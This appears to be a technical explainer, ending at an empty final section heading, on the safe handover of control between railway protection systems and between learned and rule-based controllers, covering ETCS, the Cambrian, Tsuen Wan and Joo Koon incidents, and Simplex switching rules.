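# Safe handover of control between rule-based and learned safety systems

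## What is handed over when one safety controller replaces another

A safety controller is a device or program that keeps a machine within safe limits, for instance by braking a train that is going too fast. Some machines have more than one. A locomotive that works across borders may have a separate protection system for each network it runs on, and a car may have an automated driving system alongside an emergency braking function. A handover is the transfer of authority over an actuator, such as the brakes, from one controller to another. The safety state is everything that must stay in force or stay known across the handover for the machine to remain safe. It includes obvious facts, such as that the brake is on, and less obvious ones, such as that the brake came on because the train ran past a stop signal and must stay on until the train stops.

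Each controller normally maintains its own part of this state. When the outgoing controller stops commanding the brake, the command ends unless an engineer has arranged otherwise, and the incoming controller starts from whatever it has measured or received. Railway engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1999, when the revision history of UNISIG's *Specific Transmission Module FFFIS* (2023) begins. In that document, a group of signalling manufacturers sets out how European trains connect their old and new protection systems. Both systems follow written rules, so the railway specifications are good evidence about handovers in general but only indirect evidence about handovers to a learned controller.

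### Two kinds of controller, three ways to combine them

A rule-based supervisor is a controller whose protective behaviour follows explicitly written rules. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) gives the common reasons for wanting both. Rules dominate safety-critical systems because people can read them, but handwritten rules work poorly when they must serve several aims at once, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, and they can contain hidden errors. A trained network handles this complexity better, but it is hard to trace how it reached a decision.

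One way to combine a rule-based and a learned controller is to have one drive while the other supervises. The supervisor checks the driving controller against a set of limits and takes over the brake only when the driving controller breaks one. This handover is brief, and a second one follows because the supervisor eventually has to give the brake back.

Replacement is the simpler arrangement, in which one controller takes over another's job, as happens when a train crosses from one country's signalling system to another's. Aksjonov and Kyrki's design is a very fast version of this. A rule-based safety controller and a neural network both compute an action at every time step, and switching logic sends exactly one of the two actions to the actuators. It chooses the network's action unless that action conflicts with safety. They tested the design only in simulation, at 50 steps a second, on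 a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Control in such a design could in principle switch many times within one turn, whereas a train changes its protection system at a known place on the line.

In the remaining arrangement, both controllers can command the same brake at the same time. *L-NTC Principle Considerations for Driver Training*, guidance from the British rail industry body Rail Delivery Group, describes such a case. On lines where the older national signalling governs the train, the newer European equipment should stay passive, but it can still apply the brakes if it detects a system or vehicle error. Real trains therefore mix the arrangements, since the national system has replaced the European one as supervisor while the European one has kept its access to the brake.

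### ETCS, national systems and ATO

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed. A movement authority gives the train permission to run as far as a specific location. The train receives it by radio or from balises, which are passive transponders on the track. The on-board unit uses this authority, the line's speed limits and a model of the train's brakes to calculate how fast the train may go. *What is ETCS?* (Railway News, 2025) explains that the unit does this continuously and brakes automatically when the driver exceeds the limit. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2023) lists three strengths of intervention. ETCS can cut traction power alone, cut power and apply the full service brake (the ordinary one), or cut power and apply the emergency brake. The glossary also sorts lines into levels. Level 1 relies mainly on balises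 and keeps the conventional lineside signals, while Level 2 uses radio. Level 0 covers track with no working train protection. On a Level NTC line, an older national system supervises the train.

These national systems (NTC, for national train control) are the country-specific protection systems that ETCS is replacing. EU lawmakers, in a signalling regulation that Lexaris reproduces, describe them as a serious hindrance to running locomotives across borders but necessary wherever ETCS is missing. A train that needs one carries a Specific Transmission Module (STM), the on-board unit that runs the national system alongside ETCS. An STM passes through several states before it commands anything. In cold standby it is configured, but its track receiver is off. In hot standby it receives and processes live data from the national track equipment but does not yet supervise the train. It supervises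 only in the state that UNISIG calls "Data Available". UNISIG allows only one STM to supervise at a time and makes ETCS responsible for applying the emergency brake if that STM fails, so ETCS must help protect the train even on track it does not supervise.

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train while a separate protection system supervises it, in the sense above. In what ERA defines as automatic driving mode, ATO controls traction and braking in place of the driver and follows a journey profile, while ETCS continues to protect the train against excess speed and against running past the end of its authority. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* sets out the usual grades of automation, from grade 0 (a driver runs on sight, with no automation) through grade 2 (the train runs itself between stops, and a driver starts it and works the doors) to grade 4 (no staff on board). ATO does not require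 machine learning, since ordinary control rules can follow a journey profile. The German project described there studied learned functions for the narrower task of detecting obstacles on lines where trains run without a driver in the cab.

### Five kinds of safety state

Safety state comes in five kinds. They are worth separating because a handover can preserve one and lose another.

The simplest thing to hand over is an actuator command that is already in force. Suppose a national system is holding the emergency brake on through its STM. UNISIG gives an STM access to the ETCS brake interface only while that STM is active. Once the STM returns to standby, its command can no longer reach the brake through ETCS (a national system may have its own wiring). The brake would then release unless other equipment, such as ETCS itself, were also demanding it.

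A latched trip includes a release condition as well as a brake command. A trip is a protective action, typically emergency braking, that starts when the train breaks a safety limit. A latch keeps that action in force after its cause has gone, until a defined reset, and the release condition is the explicit test for ending it. ERA's *Generic ETCS Driver's Handbook* (first issued in 2020, with an updated version presented in March 2026) describes the ETCS version for drivers. According to its chapter *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, the driver can acknowledge a trip only once the train is at a standstill, so slowing to a permitted speed is not enough. In Levels 1 and 2 the emergency brake command ends after that acknowledgement, but the driver still needs the signaller's authorisation to continue in the same direction. If the incoming controller receives the brake command but no record of the trip,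 its inputs show a train below the speed limit with its brakes on for no visible reason, and it may well release them. A learned controller has this problem if it works only from current readings. Aksjonov and Kyrki's network is of this type. It is a feedforward network, which carries nothing over from one time step to the next, so a past trip could affect its output only if the designers supplied the trip as an input.

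Restrictions on movement, such as the movement authority or a speed limit over a bridge or through a curve, define where the train may go and how fast. If the whole set is missing, the equipment can detect it. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, another handbook chapter, lists a trip with the message "No track description", which occurs when the on-board unit has no speed restrictions and gradients stored. A single missing entry is harder to detect, because when a handover drops the limit for one bridge from an otherwise complete list, the incoming controller has no information showing that the limit is missing.

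Internal memory is whatever a controller has built up from past readings. ETCS, for example, estimates the train's position as a distance from a balise it has detected, with allowances for how far the odometer may have over- or under-read. A controller that takes over without that reference has to wait for another one. Hot standby exists partly to let the incoming system collect track information before it needs any. But UNISIG's table of state changes also permits an STM to go straight from cold standby to supervising the train, without having received any messages from the national track equipment while it waited.

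A handover also includes the knowledge of who is responsible. ERA's glossary defines an ETCS mode as an operating state with a specified split of responsibilities between the system and the driver, so a change of mode also changes what the driver must do. In trip mode, the driver has no responsibility for the movement of the train. ERA's *National System (SN)* explains that in national system mode, the driver's responsibility depends on which national system is running, and the driver has to acknowledge the change. This kind of safety state can be lost even when all the equipment works, if the driver expects the system to brake for something that the newly active system does not supervise.

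### Neither controller in charge, or both

Two basic faults can occur during the transfer. The outgoing controller may release the actuator before the incoming one takes control, or both may operate as if they control it.

A gap with neither controller in charge can occur because one is slow or because one is waiting for the other. UNISIG covers a case of waiting, in which a train passes from one national system to another while the old system is still working through a trip, and the unfinished trip delays the activation of the new system. If the old system stopped sending its brake command during this delay, the train could run "without supervision", so ETCS holds the emergency brake itself until the old system has stood down (or, if that system has failed, until the train has stopped). UNISIG also gives an STM 5 seconds to report that it has taken charge after being ordered to, and 10 seconds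 for most other changes of state, after which ETCS treats the module as failed. Taking charge has the shorter limit because UNISIG considers it the most safety-critical change.

The danger of having both controllers in charge depends on the actuator and on how the equipment combines their commands. If either controller can apply the brakes, and they release only when neither is commanding them, the harm from a double command is an unnecessary stop. It is much more dangerous for the brakes to follow the latest command, because a controller that has detected no danger can then cancel the braking of one that has. For steering, there is no safe way to combine a command to go left with a command to go right.

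If the incoming controller has to wait until the outgoing one has gone, there is a gap, and if it may start early, there is an overlap, so fixing one fault tends to cause the other. UNISIG avoids overlap by having ETCS order an STM to take charge only when no other STM reports that it is supervising. Something must then cover the gap that remains, and on a train it is usually the brake.

### A worked example: seven seconds without brakes

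Take a train at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at a steady 1 m/s². A train at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) = 30² / (2 × 1) = 450 m

to stop. Suppose that the train begins to brake exactly 450 m before the point where it should stop, and that a handover at that moment removes the brake force for 7 seconds. The train keeps its speed during the gap and covers

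*x* = *v* × *t* = 30 × 7 = 210 m.

After the gap it still needs the full 450 m, so it stops 210 m too late. Its speed at the intended stopping point follows from the same braking formula, read backwards. At that point the train has 210 m of braking left to do, and the speed from which it can stop in a distance *x* is

*v*ₚ = √(2*ax*) = √(2 × 1 × 210) ≈ 20.5 m/s,

or about 74 km/h. Counting forwards gives the same answer: the train has 450 − 210 = 240 m in which to brake before the intended point, and 30² − 2 × 1 × 240 = 420, whose square root is 20.5.

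| Gap in braking | Extra distance | Speed at the intended stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 2 s | 60 m | 11.0 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 5 s | 150 m | 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 7 s | 210 m | 20.5 m/s (74 km/h) |
| 10 s | 300 m | 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) |

The extra distance grows in proportion to the gap, but the passing speed grows with its square root, so short gaps do more harm than one might guess. A single second without brakes is enough to carry the train past its stopping point at 28 km/h. (The 5 and 10 second rows match UNISIG's time limits in length only. Those are deadlines for a module to report its state, and UNISIG does not allow the brake to be off for that long.)

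If the gap comes later in the braking, *v* in the formula for the extra distance is the train's speed when the gap begins. At 15 m/s, a 7-second gap adds 105 m, and the train passes the intended stopping point at 14.5 m/s. Below 14 m/s, the train reaches that point before the brakes return and passes it at the speed it had when the gap began.

The sums assume level track, no drag and full braking immediately. Drag would slow the train a little during the gap, and a downhill gradient would speed it up. Instant braking is the least realistic assumption, because real brakes need time to build up force. UNISIG includes the build-up times of the service and emergency brakes in the data that ETCS passes to each STM. If a train's brakes fully release during a gap, they must build up force again after the command returns, which adds to the 210 m.

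## Railway accidents and incidents in which safety information was lost at a changeover

Official investigations have traced three railway cases to safety information lost at a changeover. Such a loss can go unnoticed until a train reaches the place where the information is needed. In Wales in 2017, a signalling computer restarted without its temporary speed restrictions. In Singapore the same year, a train lost the protective zone around it on a line where old signalling met new. In Hong Kong in 2019, a standby computer took over without the data that should have kept two trains apart at a crossover. None of the software involved had a learned component.

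### Wales: a restart without the speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. They have used ETCS Level 2 since 2011, as a pilot for the rest of Britain, and have no lineside signals. A computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre (RBC), sends each train its movement authority and the accompanying speed limits. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) that seven temporary speed restrictions were in force on 19 October 2017. All were on the coastal route to Pwllheli and were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train. The restrictions had no trackside signs. Drivers learned of them only from a weekly notice they had to read and from the cab display, which depended on the RBC.

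The RBC kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but kept temporary ones in volatile memory, which a restart wipes. A second system, GEST (from the French for a temporary signalling management post), held a copy of the temporary limits. Signallers typed each one into a GEST terminal, and a GEST server passed it to the RBC. After any RBC restart, the server was supposed to send the whole set again.

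Just after 23:00 that evening the RBC restarted. A train at Machynlleth had requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train, and the programmers had designed the RBC to restart as the safe response to such a conflict. Restarts like this happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each was in effect a handover, because the software that resumed control had its predecessor's permanent data but none of its temporary data. This time the GEST server did not send the temporary restrictions, so the RBC came back with none. A railway can legitimately have no temporary restrictions, so nothing in the RBC's own data pointed to a fault.

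The server's program had several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One exchanged data with the RBC, another exchanged data with the signallers' terminal, and the "Operation thread" carried data between the two. RAIB concluded that the Operation thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The database stored each restriction twice, once with its location in kilometres and once as a distance from a balise, and both entries had to carry the same identity. Engineers at the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), built a replica of the system and found that if the two identities differed, the thread stopped when a server started up and read the database. The server could then run indefinitely with no outward sign of the fault, because the RBC still had its own copy of the restrictions. The restrictions would be lost only if the RBC restarted.

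RAIB could not prove the corruption because staff cleared the database and overwrote the event logs while trying to restore the service. But the circumstantial evidence is good. During the repair work, a technician reloaded the second, standby server with data from the first and restarted it, which produced the same error message as the replica later did. The first server restarted properly once staff had cleared its database. The test also suggests that the standby server could not have served as a clean backup, because it updated its database from the main one every five seconds and so would have copied the corruption.

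The designers had provided a check against a failed upload. After a restart, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list before they could click a button to release the RBC for traffic. Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The RBC had to meet SIL 4, but the designers built GEST only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' comparison to make up the difference. However, the terminal received its information through the Operation thread, and when that thread stopped, both the upload and the check on it failed. The terminal kept showing the picture from before the restart, with a green flag at every restriction, and the server enabled the release button that it should have blocked. The signallers followed their procedure and authorised normal working at about 23:19.

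The fault gave some visible signs, but staff could easily miss them. In a normal restart the flags turn red, vanish, and return one at a time in green. With this fault they all return green at once, and the signallers had no duty to watch for this. An error message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and neither the training nor the manual explained what it meant. The server checked its links to the RBC and to the terminal every half second, but both links were working and no such check covered the thread between them.

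On the morning of 20 October three trains ran over the affected line, and none of their drivers reported a missing restriction. RAIB notes that staff rely heavily on the speed information from the equipment and that this may override what they recall from the weekly notice. At about 10:02 the fourth train, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to provide warning time for people at a crossing. If they first see the train at a fixed distance, a speed of 80 km/h leaves them three-eighths of that time, for example 6 seconds instead of 16. No accident followed, and the driver reported a fault with his display after passing through. A signalling technician then found that no train was receiving the restrictions. Normal working resumed at 15:50, after staff had re-entered every restriction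 and used a test train to confirm that each one reached the cab.

RAIB traced the use of a single thread for both the upload and the display to an unwritten requirement. The signallers' check could work only if the display took its data by a different path from the upload, but this condition was in neither the system requirements nor the software requirements, and the team in Spain that wrote the software was probably unaware of it. One of the safety requirements was that the displayed data must match the data in the RBC, but the corresponding test would not have exposed a stopped thread.

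The outside reviewers also missed it. The Welsh version of GEST was based on one for a French high-speed line, and the independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It then closed the objection based on a review by the French railway SNCF. But the French design was still changing, and the French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, because the GEST terminal there was far from the signallers and checking it after each restart would have been awkward. The same change would have prevented the loss in Wales. Ansaldo could have made it after the Welsh line opened, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the display.

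RAIB made five recommendations. The most direct is that Hitachi provide a technical solution, to SIL 4, to ensure that the RBC has the correct temporary restrictions when it returns to service after a restart. RAIB also recommends that Hitachi review its safety processes so that its engineers find weaknesses such as a shared data path. For this, it suggests error messages that reach users and software that guards against faulty stored data. The other three recommendations are mainly for Network Rail, which owns the line. They are to write a mandatory procedure for its role as a buyer of safety software, share lessons from software failures more widely, and ensure staff save the data from a failure before they clear the system.

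Meanwhile, control centre staff began entering all restrictions by hand after a restart and running a test train. They later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart and an independent check against a separate data logger, which avoids the shared path. The permanent remedies took longer. The regulator's first progress letter, ORR's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020), lists only the review of Hitachi's processes as implemented. ORR (2021) added the saving of data, and Stewart (2023), writing for the regulator, closed the recommendation on Network Rail's role as a buyer. Stewart (2024) closed the remaining two, including the technical solution, more than six years after the incident.

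### Hong Kong: a standby computer without the crossover

In early 2019, MTR Corporation, Hong Kong's rail operator, was testing new signalling on its Tsuen Wan line at night, when no passengers were travelling. The new system used communications-based train control (CBTC), in which each train reports its position and speed by radio. A computer called a zone controller works out the safe distances between trains and tells each one how far it may go. The controller must also prevent two trains from entering the same crossover, a short track that lets trains pass from one line to the other. To do this, it kept data on every "conflict zone", including which trains were using it and which routes they held. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) regulates railway safety in Hong Kong. Its investigation report, *Incident of the New Signalling System Testing on MTR Tsuen Wan Line*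 (2019), describes what happened to that data when control moved to another computer.

The line had three zone controllers for each stretch of track. Controller A was in control, and controller B was in hot standby, continuously synchronised with A. Controller C, in "warm standby", received only part of A's data and would take over if A and B both failed. The supplier, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, normally provided two controllers. Felix Schmid, a signalling specialist who advised EMSD, found that MTR had specifically asked for the third to meet its demanding availability targets.

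Every 100 milliseconds, the controller in charge sent its changing data to controller C, but it deliberately left out six kinds of data about train routes, including the conflict zones and the control of points and signals. If bad data had brought down A and B, a complete copy would probably have brought down C as well. The Welsh standby server, which copied everything, shows that this concern was reasonable. However, C then had to rebuild the missing data correctly just after A and B had failed.

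To rebuild a complete record of each conflict zone, C first prepared an empty space in its memory. It then had to run a subroutine that combined fixed data from its own database, such as the zone's identity, with current readings from the trackside equipment, such as the number of objects in the zone and the trains and routes using it. A programming error introduced during a software change in July 2017 prevented the subroutine from running when C took charge. C's working memory therefore held no record of the conflict zone at Central station's crossover, and without it the automatic train protection could not keep a second train out of that zone when it was occupied.

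The error remained in the software for 20 months, and EMSD attributes much of this to the documents. The design papers stated that C would not receive existing route requests, route authorisations and movement authority limits, but did not mention that it would also lack the conflict zones. The people who checked the software worked from these papers, so they had no written requirement for rebuilding the zones to test against. The supplier had also not fully assessed the risks of C's unusual design. Neither the factory tests nor the tests on the line thoroughly covered conflicting routes with both A and B out of action.

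MTR's independent safety assessor, Arthur D. Little, had given warnings about the software in general. It reported in October 2018 that shortcomings in the safety assurance could lead to an unsafe event, and it raised the matter again in February 2019 and on 5 March, 13 days before the collision. It did not believe that the system fully met the recognised standards, and it considered the chance of an unsafe event unacceptably high. After several meetings with the supplier about this, MTR postponed the opening by six months, but the night-time drills continued. Roderick Smith, another of EMSD's advisers, found that nobody had told MTR clearly that further tests carried an unacceptable risk or that it should stop them until new software arrived. The assessor's terms of reference did not cover whether the system was ready for tests with trains. TPD System Asia, a railway safety consultancy that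 EMSD also engaged, found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills because of a lack of proper communication.

On 18 March 2019 MTR held its ninth drill, with 34 trains, to practise for a rush-hour failure of A and B. C took over the stretch of line that includes Central. At 02:44 one train was leaving Central over the crossover at 31 km/h when another, arriving from Admiralty at 19 km/h, ran into its side. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed two bogies (the wheeled frames under a car) of the other. Both drivers went to hospital for examination and left the same day. Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that trains between Admiralty and Central did not run for two days.

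EMSD's engineers reproduced the collision in simulators by loading the same software version and setting up the same situation at the same place. This is strong evidence that simulating two trains on conflicting routes, with A and B out of action, would have revealed the error without putting a train at risk. It is less clear whether more inspection of the code would have helped. An extra round of software checks, nearly complete by 1 March 2019, had found nothing. The supplier had not finished an independent software audit on schedule. EMSD thought this audit might have found the error, but its own consultants thought it might not have. Smith cautions that simulation covers only the situations its designers imagine beforehand. The scenario missed here was foreseeable, since MTR had ordered a third controller to deal with it.

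MTR's investigation panel agreed with EMSD about the programming error, and MTR blamed its contractor. EMSD replied that the operator should avoid relying too heavily on a contractor and should have been especially alert because the design was non-standard. It also noted that the panel had not discussed the MTR project team's role in supervising the work.

MTR suspended all tests of the new system and promised four changes. It would extend the safety assessor's remit to tests with trains, make the training simulator cover more situations, have a joint safety committee manage testing on the line, and consider with its experts whether to introduce the standby computer, controller C, in stages or use some alternative. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Subcommittee on Matters Relating to Railways* (2021), MTR and the contractor instead agreed not to use controller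 C when the new signalling enters service, on this line or any other. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) describes a revised plan that starts from a standardised design. Without controller C, the railway loses some availability but no longer depends on rebuilding safety data during a double failure.

### Singapore: a train that lost its protective zone

Less detail has been published on the collision at Joo Koon station, because Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) released only a summary of its findings. In November 2017, the East-West Line was partway through a change from its old signalling to a CBTC system from Thales. The new system used a "protective bubble" around each train to keep other trains at a safe distance. Transport minister Khaw (2018) told Parliament in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*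 that a software logic issue in the new system had left one train without its bubble. LTA later located the problem at the interface between the old signalling and the new.

If the accounts of LTA's findings are right, the train lost its protective bubble in at least two steps. Malay Mail (2017) reported the preliminary version, in which the train left Ulu Pandan depot with its protection and lost it when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers* gives the reading of Giam, a politician, of the fuller December findings. He describes two bubbles, one of which failed as the train left the depot and the other when it passed a trackside device at Clementi. Both accounts say the train lost protection on the way, but the December findings add that one layer was already missing by then.

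Without the bubble, the new system's profile of the six-car train was that of a three-car train. New Straits Times' *Technical glitch caused collision of SMRT trains* (2017) gives the intended gap between the two trains at Joo Koon as 10.7 metres. If the system left out the three rear cars, and those cars were together longer than 10.7 metres, a following train that kept the intended gap from the shortened profile would hit the real train.

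Neither the control centre nor the drivers intervened, because nobody knew that a bubble could disappear and they had no reason to suspect a problem with the distance between trains. Khaw said that if they had known, the driver of the second train could have switched from automatic to a restricted manual mode, or used the emergency stop button to keep the train where it was. Khaw also said that the failure conditions had to occur in a particular sequence, which Thales had not anticipated and had never met. Torque, a motoring publication, quotes LTA as saying that the software "was not configured to cater for the failure conditions".

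According to an LTA statement in Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*, the first train stopped at Joo Koon at about 8:18 on the morning of 15 November to let its passengers off because of a signalling anomaly. Its crew and the control centre therefore had a sign of a problem but not of its cause. The second train, in automatic mode, then hit the first from behind. According to the second train's logs, its driver could not apply the emergency brake in time. An early New Straits Times report put the number of injured at 28. Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, a page on an enthusiasts' site, puts it at 38, including two crew, but this figure has not been officially confirmed.

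Thales took responsibility, corrected the software and agreed to set up a simulator in Singapore so that LTA and the operator, SMRT, could test the system under local conditions before using it on the line. The quickest remedy was to stop trains crossing between the two signalling systems in service, so LTA and SMRT separated the Tuas West extension from the rest of the line until the whole line had moved to the new system.

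The Joo Koon collision and the 2019 Hong Kong collision are more alike as handover failures than in their faulty code. In both, a working train protection system allowed a movement that would have been safe if its data had been complete. The code at Joo Koon failed where old and new signalling met, while the Hong Kong fault involved a standby computer of the new system. LTA said in the week of the Hong Kong collision that, going by preliminary information, the causes were "completely different", which is fair as regards the code.

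### The missing checks

In all three cases, it would have been useful to check the controller's working data against a separate record of what it should have contained. The evidence for this is strongest in the Welsh case, where RAIB states that either monitoring the Operation thread or giving the display a separate data path would have prevented the loss. For Hong Kong, EMSD says only that fuller simulation might have exposed the error, but EMSD was able to reproduce the collision, which supports a firmer claim. Comparing the conflict zones in C's database with those in its working memory at start-up should also have exposed the error. EMSD does not propose this check, which is inferred from how the failure occurred, as is the check for Joo Koon.

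| Case | Information lost | Kind of safety state | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian Coast line, 2017 | Seven temporary speed restrictions | Restrictions on movement | Read the restrictions back from the RBC by a path separate from the upload, before trains run |
| Tsuen Wan line, 2019 | The conflict zone at Central's crossover | Internal memory, and the restriction that depended on it | Simulate the switch to controller C with two trains on conflicting routes; at start-up, compare the zones in memory with the database |
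| Joo Koon, 2017 | The protective bubble and the train's true length | Internal memory | Compare the length in the signalling system with the train's actual six cars, and bar automatic approach if they differ |

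## Switching rules between a learned controller and a rule-based backup

When a learned controller has a rule-based backup, control may switch between them many times in one journey. The switching logic has to bring in the backup early enough, and it also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. Researchers have studied this return much less than the switch to the backup.

### The Simplex architecture

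Most of these designs derive from Simplex, which has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted backup simple enough to verify, and switching logic that chooses between them. Simplex was originally designed for software upgrades rather than machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) aimed to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without stopping. The standard protection was to run several copies of a program and take a majority vote, which makes upgrades awkward. The old copies outvote the new ones until the majority have been upgraded, and then a bug in the new version brings down the system.

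Lui Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a verified check confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. There may be no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct, but the switching logic can predict the state it leads to and let the command through if the backup could still control the system from there. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within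 the range that a simpler secondary controller, based on the Boeing 747's control laws, can stabilise.

The test therefore concerns the state of the machine, not the programs. Sha and his co-authors chose this deliberately in 1995. Their model divides the machine's states into operational, hazardous and mishap states, and leaves out the controllers' internal states so that very different programs can replace each other. This is enough for speed and position, which are physical and so survive a switch, but not for the record of an earlier trip.

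### The recoverable set and the forward test

The recoverable set *R* contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup is in control. In symbols, let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state one time step after action *a* in state *s*, and let *β*(*s*) be the backup's action in state *s*. Then *R* contains no unsafe state, and

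if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is also in *R*.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. A train moving at 30 m/s, 100 m from a buffer stop, has not hit anything yet, but it needs 450 m to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s².

The forward test decides when the backup takes over. For each action *a* that the learned controller proposes, the switching logic hands over to the backup if

*f*(*s*, *a*) is not in *R*.

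The logic has to do this before the action reaches the actuators. If it waited until the system had left *R*, the backup would take over in a state that its guarantee does not cover.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simulated rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles, with a neural network in control and a backup that begins by braking to a stop. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so from top speed it needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. The designers also want it to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and they add 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 m. At half that speed, the minimum reading is 0.26 m, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. Every 0.1 seconds, the switching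 logic simulates one step with the network's proposed action and checks whether the new state is recoverable.

Simulating one step is enough if the model is deterministic. For a system with random disturbances, the logic can compute all the states the system might reach within a step and switch if any of them lies outside *R*. A cruder method shrinks *R* by the maximum distance the state could move in one step and switches as soon as the current state is outside the smaller set. This takes little computation, but it sometimes switches to the backup when the proposed action was harmless.

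Finding *R* is easy for a rover that only has to stop, but hard for most other machines. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates to find it, and Damare, Roy and colleagues base a whole design on them in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022). A barrier certificate is a function that is at most zero in the safe region and positive outside it. If engineers can show that its value never rises above zero while the backup is in control, the system cannot leave the safe region during that time.

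*R* depends heavily on what the backup can do. In Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas, the most the backup can do is switch off the insulin pump, which doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received. Blood glucose can therefore be normal even when it is already bound to fall below the safe range. To account for this, the switching logic must simulate the patient's future glucose with the pump off, and treat the current state as recoverable only if glucose never drops below 4 mmol/L.

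These definitions set no limit on how long the backup can take to bring the system back to normal. Adhikary and Dey (2026) add a deadline in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*. The backup takes over when the system leaves its preferred operating region, and it must return the system to normal within a set time without leaving a larger safe region. They turn the deadline into a required rate of decay. For example, if an error must shrink to 2% of its size within 40 time steps, it has to fall by about 9% a step. Their measure of distance from the target uses the square of the error, so that measure has to fall by about 18% a step. They then search for the backup that can meet this requirement from the largest region. The method uses a linear model around one operating point, so the guarantee weakens as the real machine departs from that model.

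### Giving control back to the learned controller

The original Simplex had no test for returning control to the untrusted controller. Once that controller proposed an unrecoverable action, it stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it, similar to how an ETCS trip is handled. This is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade but too restrictive for a learned controller that is right nearly all the time, so Neural Simplex can return control automatically.

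Phan and colleagues require that whenever the reverse test passes, the forward test would not immediately send control back to the backup. They say that, within this constraint, the choice of reverse test does not affect safety, because the forward test still checks every later action. The choice does affect how often control switches. They propose two reverse tests. One simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control to it only if the forward test never triggers during the simulation. The other returns control to the network when the system is far enough from the switching boundary.

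The rover uses the distance version. Control returns when the nearest obstacle is at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m

away. The first term is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed, and the rest is the full-speed forward threshold of 0.41 m. The rover thus has to clear an extra 0.4 m before the network drives again. A rover that has braked to a stop close to an obstacle would never satisfy this by standing still, so the backup also turns it to a safe heading and drives it away. A train that has stopped in front of a signal has no such option. Its release condition has to depend on something other than distance, such as an acknowledgement by the driver.

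SOTER, a framework for programming safe robots by Desai and colleagues (2019), is more cautious. As Phan and colleagues describe it, SOTER returns control to the learned controller only if the system would remain safe for the next two time steps whatever any controller did. This check requires no model of the learned controller, whereas the simulation version of the reverse test has to predict what the network will do. However, SOTER also leaves the backup in control in situations that the network would have handled safely.

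While the backup drives, Neural Simplex runs the network in shadow mode, much like the hot standby of a railway module. A training program simulates the result of each action the network proposes, penalises unrecoverable actions and adjusts the network. In 10,000 simulated rover runs, the backup took over in 456 and drove for a total of 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds per affected run. To measure the effect of the retraining, Phan and colleagues let the network drive without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it triggered the forward test in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it triggered the test in 8 runs and reached the target in 970.

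The pancreas results look even better, but the researchers had deliberately undertrained the network at the start. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Both studies are simulations in which the controllers can read the full state of the system. Retraining also complicates approval, because the network that takes back control is no longer the one that engineers tested before the journey.

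### Action filters, shields and braking-path checks

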